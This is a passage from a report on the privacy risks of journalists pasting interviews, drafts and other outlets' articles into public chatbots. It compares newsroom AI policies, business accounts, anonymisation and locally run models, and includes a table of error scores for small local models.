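False alarms are another problem. Journalists at Agency A pasted in 30 press releases, which usually include a press officer's name and phone number. People who have to dismiss pointless warnings that often will soon stop reading them.

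WildChat's users had already passed two consent screens, which suggests that a general notice is weak protection. We can't tell from the log how weak it is, because people who read the screens and left are not included. A warning about a specific phone number, shown when the user is about to send it, may well work better, but Brigham and colleagues support this with a 2017 survey of research on privacy and security nudges rather than a trial with journalists.

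### Rules on confidential material and drafts

The Associated Press released its first guidance on generative AI on 16 August 2023, according to Poynter (2023). In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett urged AP staff not to put confidential or sensitive information into AI tools. She also told them to treat anything a chatbot wrote as unvetted source material, and not to use ChatGPT for publishable content. That last rule would have prohibited most of what the journalists at Agencies A and B did.

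The AP revised its guidelines in July 2026. Its journalists may now use AI for transcription, translation, document summaries and other tasks, according to MediaPost's brief summary, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which doesn't mention confidential material. These tasks can involve pasting in far more of a source's words than a request for a headline does, so the 2023 advice matters more now.

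The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, has a stricter rule. In August 2023, its editor in chief, Sisi Wei, said its journalists could not put paragraphs into ChatGPT because they would lose control over where the text went (Nieman Lab, *What We're Reading*, 2023). In *Should AI Write My Headline?*, Navaroli (2026) recommends that other journalists adopt The Markup's ban on putting unpublished drafts into public chatbots. The ban doesn't appear in the AI section of the ethics policy on The Markup's website, so it may be an internal rule.

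The Oregon broadcaster OPB has the clearest wording. Its undated policy bars staff from uploading unpublished reporting to public AI systems, including interview transcripts, reporters' notes and off-the-record conversations. Under this rule, a reporter with a WhatsApp interview doesn't have to decide whether it is sensitive.

The Open Notebook's *AI Policy* applies a similar ban to both editors and contributors, which is useful for any outlet that relies on freelancers. But it allows AI transcription of interviews, and many transcription services also send recordings to an outside company.

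The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, covers that gap in its undated advice on written policies. It suggests a newsroom could ban online transcription of confidential interviews but allow transcription with software on the reporter's own computer. More generally, it recommends listing the kinds of information staff must not share, such as source recordings and transcripts, and applying the list to whole categories of tools. A list of banned products would soon be out of date, and many AI features are built into software newsrooms already use. The foundation also advises newsrooms to spell out any exceptions and tell staff what technical help and training they can get.

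Some editors prefer broad principles. Tav Klitgaard, chief executive of the Danish outlet Zetland, argues in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that detailed rules go out of date quickly. He doubts that anyone at Zetland looks at its policy, so he relies on regular discussion of ethics and data privacy. That may work in a newsroom with a strong shared culture, but a principle such as "protect your sources" only helps a reporter who realises that pasting text into a chatbot gives it to someone else. A short list of material to keep out of chatbots, including interview transcripts, makes this obvious.

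### Business accounts and removing details

Providers tend to leave business customers' text out of training, and some customers write that limit into a contract. Navaroli cites California State University, whose $16.9 million deal with OpenAI bars the company from training its models on the university's data. She still advises journalists with business accounts not to enter confidential material, because customers can't see what happens to their text once they send it.

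A contract also doesn't stop the authorities from obtaining text. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, according to figures that Bradshaw reproduces.

WildChat shows another limit. It used OpenAI's models through the API, but any restriction on OpenAI's use of the text did not stop the WildChat team from publishing it. A journalist therefore needs to know who runs the website as well as which company made the model.

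Removing identifying details first reduces the harm if a conversation becomes public. Bradshaw suggests replacing names with codes and keeping the key outside the chat. But he warns about "jigsaw identification", in which someone combines harmless-looking details to work out who a person is. In a small community, a child's age, school and illness could be enough.

He also suggests describing a document instead of uploading it. That could work for a reporter who wants advice on structuring a story. It would be much less useful to the journalists in the study, who mostly wanted finished articles, because a chatbot can't quote an interview it hasn't seen.

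### Models on the newsroom's own computers

A journalist can avoid sending text to a provider by downloading a language model and running it on a laptop or an office server. In The Markup's *How I'm trying to use generative AI as a journalism engineer ethically* (2024), an engineer describes doing this on a three-year-old laptop to transcribe audio and extract text from PDFs. The local models were slower and less capable than online ones, but good enough for the work.

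Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested the idea on a harder task in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*. They built a system that plans a series of searches through a collection of documents, writes a report on each search with citations, and merges the reports into a summary. They ran it on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, using small models from Google (Gemma), Alibaba (Qwen) and OpenAI (GPT-OSS). One collection held 64 articles and reports on AI's environmental impact, and the other held 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. A full run typically took two to three hours.

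To measure errors, the researchers gave each invented claim 1 point if it was minor, 2 if major and 3 if critical, then averaged the totals across a model's search reports.

| Model | AI and environment | Trump golf course |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.57 | Ran out of memory |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.50 | 1.50 |

Qwen was the most reliable, with the equivalent of one or two minor errors per report. GPT-OSS did well on the golf course documents but badly on the environmental ones, where it often cited documents and facts it had not found in its searches. Hagar and colleagues suggest that it drew on its training data, which probably covered environmental topics well. If so, locally run models may be more reliable on obscure local subjects than on well-known ones, though two collections are too few to show this.

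Even Qwen introduced two severe errors while merging its reports on the golf course, and the system had no step for correcting mistakes. Newer models should do better, but a newsroom would still have to check every claim.

The experiment shows that a small newsroom could search confidential documents on an ordinary laptop. It provides less evidence about drafting articles, which the researchers didn't test and which is mostly what Agencies A and B wanted.

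### Three cases from the study

The table applies these measures to the WhatsApp conversation, an unpublished draft, and another outlet's article that a journalist wants the chatbot to rewrite.

| Measure | WhatsApp conversation | Unpublished draft | Another outlet's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about phone numbers | Catches the number, misses the health details | Helps only if the draft contains contact details | No help |
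| Ban on confidential material | Prevents the disclosure, if followed | Helps if the rule names drafts | No help |
| Business account | Limits training, but the provider still receives the text | Limits training, but the provider still receives the text | No help |
| Removing identifying details | Helps, but the family may still be recognisable | Helps, but the story itself is still readable | No help |
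| Local model | Keeps the text in the newsroom | Keeps the text in the newsroom | No help |
| Requirement to start from original reporting | No help | No help | Prevents simple rewriting, if followed |

The best choice was not to paste the WhatsApp conversation into an outside chatbot. A local model would have been a reasonable alternative, because the details would have stayed with the people the family expected to have them.

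Drafts vary more in how sensitive they are. A business account seems adequate for a story about a park budget that will be public tomorrow, but not for an investigation that names someone the reporter may later leave out. A total ban like The Markup's is simpler to follow, but it also rules out some harmless uses.

Giving a model another outlet's article raises little privacy concern, because the text is already public. A local model would rewrite it just as easily, and would leave no log in which researchers could find the instruction to hide the source. A rule about reporting and credit would help here. The German news agency dpa (2026) requires every AI-assisted item to begin with an original contribution that one of its own journalists has written and verified, and it applies its AI rules to freelancers too. The 13 requests in which journalists at Agency B supplied only other outlets'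 reporting would have broken dpa's requirement for an original contribution. The Markup promises to attribute information it did not collect itself, which would also cover a rewrite that added some new reporting.

None of these measures protects sources from their own use of chatbots. SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to newsrooms anonymously, changed its recommended guidance for sources on 24 September 2026. According to SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*, people preparing to contact a newsroom should avoid any service linked to their identity, including chatbots and search engines they are logged in to, because others may use their history against them. This advice could greatly help a whistleblower who might otherwise ask ChatGPT to polish a tip, but it would not have helped the parent in the WhatsApp case, whose words reached the chatbot through the journalist.

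### Do the rules reach the outlets that need them?

Many of the most detailed rules come from large or specialist organisations, but the two outlets in the study are small. Russell and colleagues looked for public AI policies at the 200 newspapers whose flagged articles they had checked for disclosure. They found no policy at 186, policies that allowed AI at 12, and policies that prohibited it at two.

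The sample includes only newspapers with at least one article that the detector flagged, so it doesn't represent all American newspapers. But a policy would matter most at these newspapers. The two that prohibited AI had each published a flagged article. The detector could have been wrong about those two articles, but a ban doesn't prove that nobody uses a chatbot.

Some of the 186 may have internal policies. The American Journalism Project's *Developing an AI usage policy in your news organization* reports that about half of a group of outlets had a policy or were drafting one. Four had public policies, three had internal ones and six were drafting theirs. Internal rules can protect sources just as well as public ones, but readers can't hold an outlet to a rule they haven't seen. Trusting News, which encourages outlets to publish their policies, estimates that fewer than half of American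 outlets have done so (Bauder, 2026, *More complex by the day*).

A newsroom's AI policy may not give useful advice on privacy. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, reviewed three academic papers that together covered 97 newsroom policies. The policies focused more on what AI tools produce than on the tools themselves, and rarely gave practical guidance on using other companies' products. This is a serious gap, because the WhatsApp disclosure happened before the chatbot produced any text.

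Small outlets can adapt Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) instead of writing their own rules from scratch. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) reports that the Society of Professional Journalists is also revising its ethics code, partly because of AI, but that the code will remain voluntary. Outlets can also choose not to follow Poynter's template.

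#### Unapproved tools

Some journalists use chatbots that their employers haven't approved. Digiday's *WTF is 'shadow AI,' and why should publishers care?* describes the practice, drawing on interviews with lawyers and publishing executives, but doesn't estimate how common it is. Michael Yang, an adviser on AI at the law firm Husch Blackwell, points out that an employer can hardly police an app on someone's personal phone. Large publishers can draw up lists of approved tools, but small ones have fewer resources for vetting them.

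Use of the WildChat chatbot would have been especially hard to police because it was free and required no account. Brigham and colleagues don't report whether editors at either agency knew about the chatbot or had approved it. Editors who had encouraged its use needed better rules, but a new rule might have changed little if they didn't know journalists were using it.

Yang suggests that staff may turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones aren't good enough. A ban on public chatbots is therefore more likely to work if the newsroom also gives staff a safer tool that is good enough for their work.

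Training could help too. A report by the consultancy FT Strategies found that skills gaps were the most common barrier to adopting AI, at 61%, according to CJR. This figure concerns adoption in general, so it doesn't measure how many journalists know what to keep out of a chatbot. Reuters already requires everyone to take an updated AI course each year, and The Wall Street Journal explains to staff why they should use business-grade tools.

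### The case for using chatbots

Brigham and colleagues focus on risks but acknowledge that other researchers may find benefits. For a small newsroom, the main benefit is saving time. Newsberg's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), written for a newsroom of one, describes AI tools as a potential "lifeline" for work that would otherwise be slow and expensive.

Newsrooms that banned pasting confidential material into chatbots would still keep much of the benefit of chatbots, because much of what the journalists in the study pasted in was already public. For example, using a chatbot to turn a public event listing into a short notice exposes nobody and may give a reporter time to attend a council meeting.

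Deciding how to handle interviews is harder. At The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, some reporters gather quotes and information, a computer writes the story, and a person edits it. Its editor, Chris Quinn, defends this as the best use of limited resources, according to Bauder. A newsroom that works this way with a public chatbot can't follow OPB's rule, because the chatbot writes the story from the reporter's unpublished notes. The newsroom could use a business account for routine interviews, tell sources it does so, and keep anything told in confidence on its own computers.
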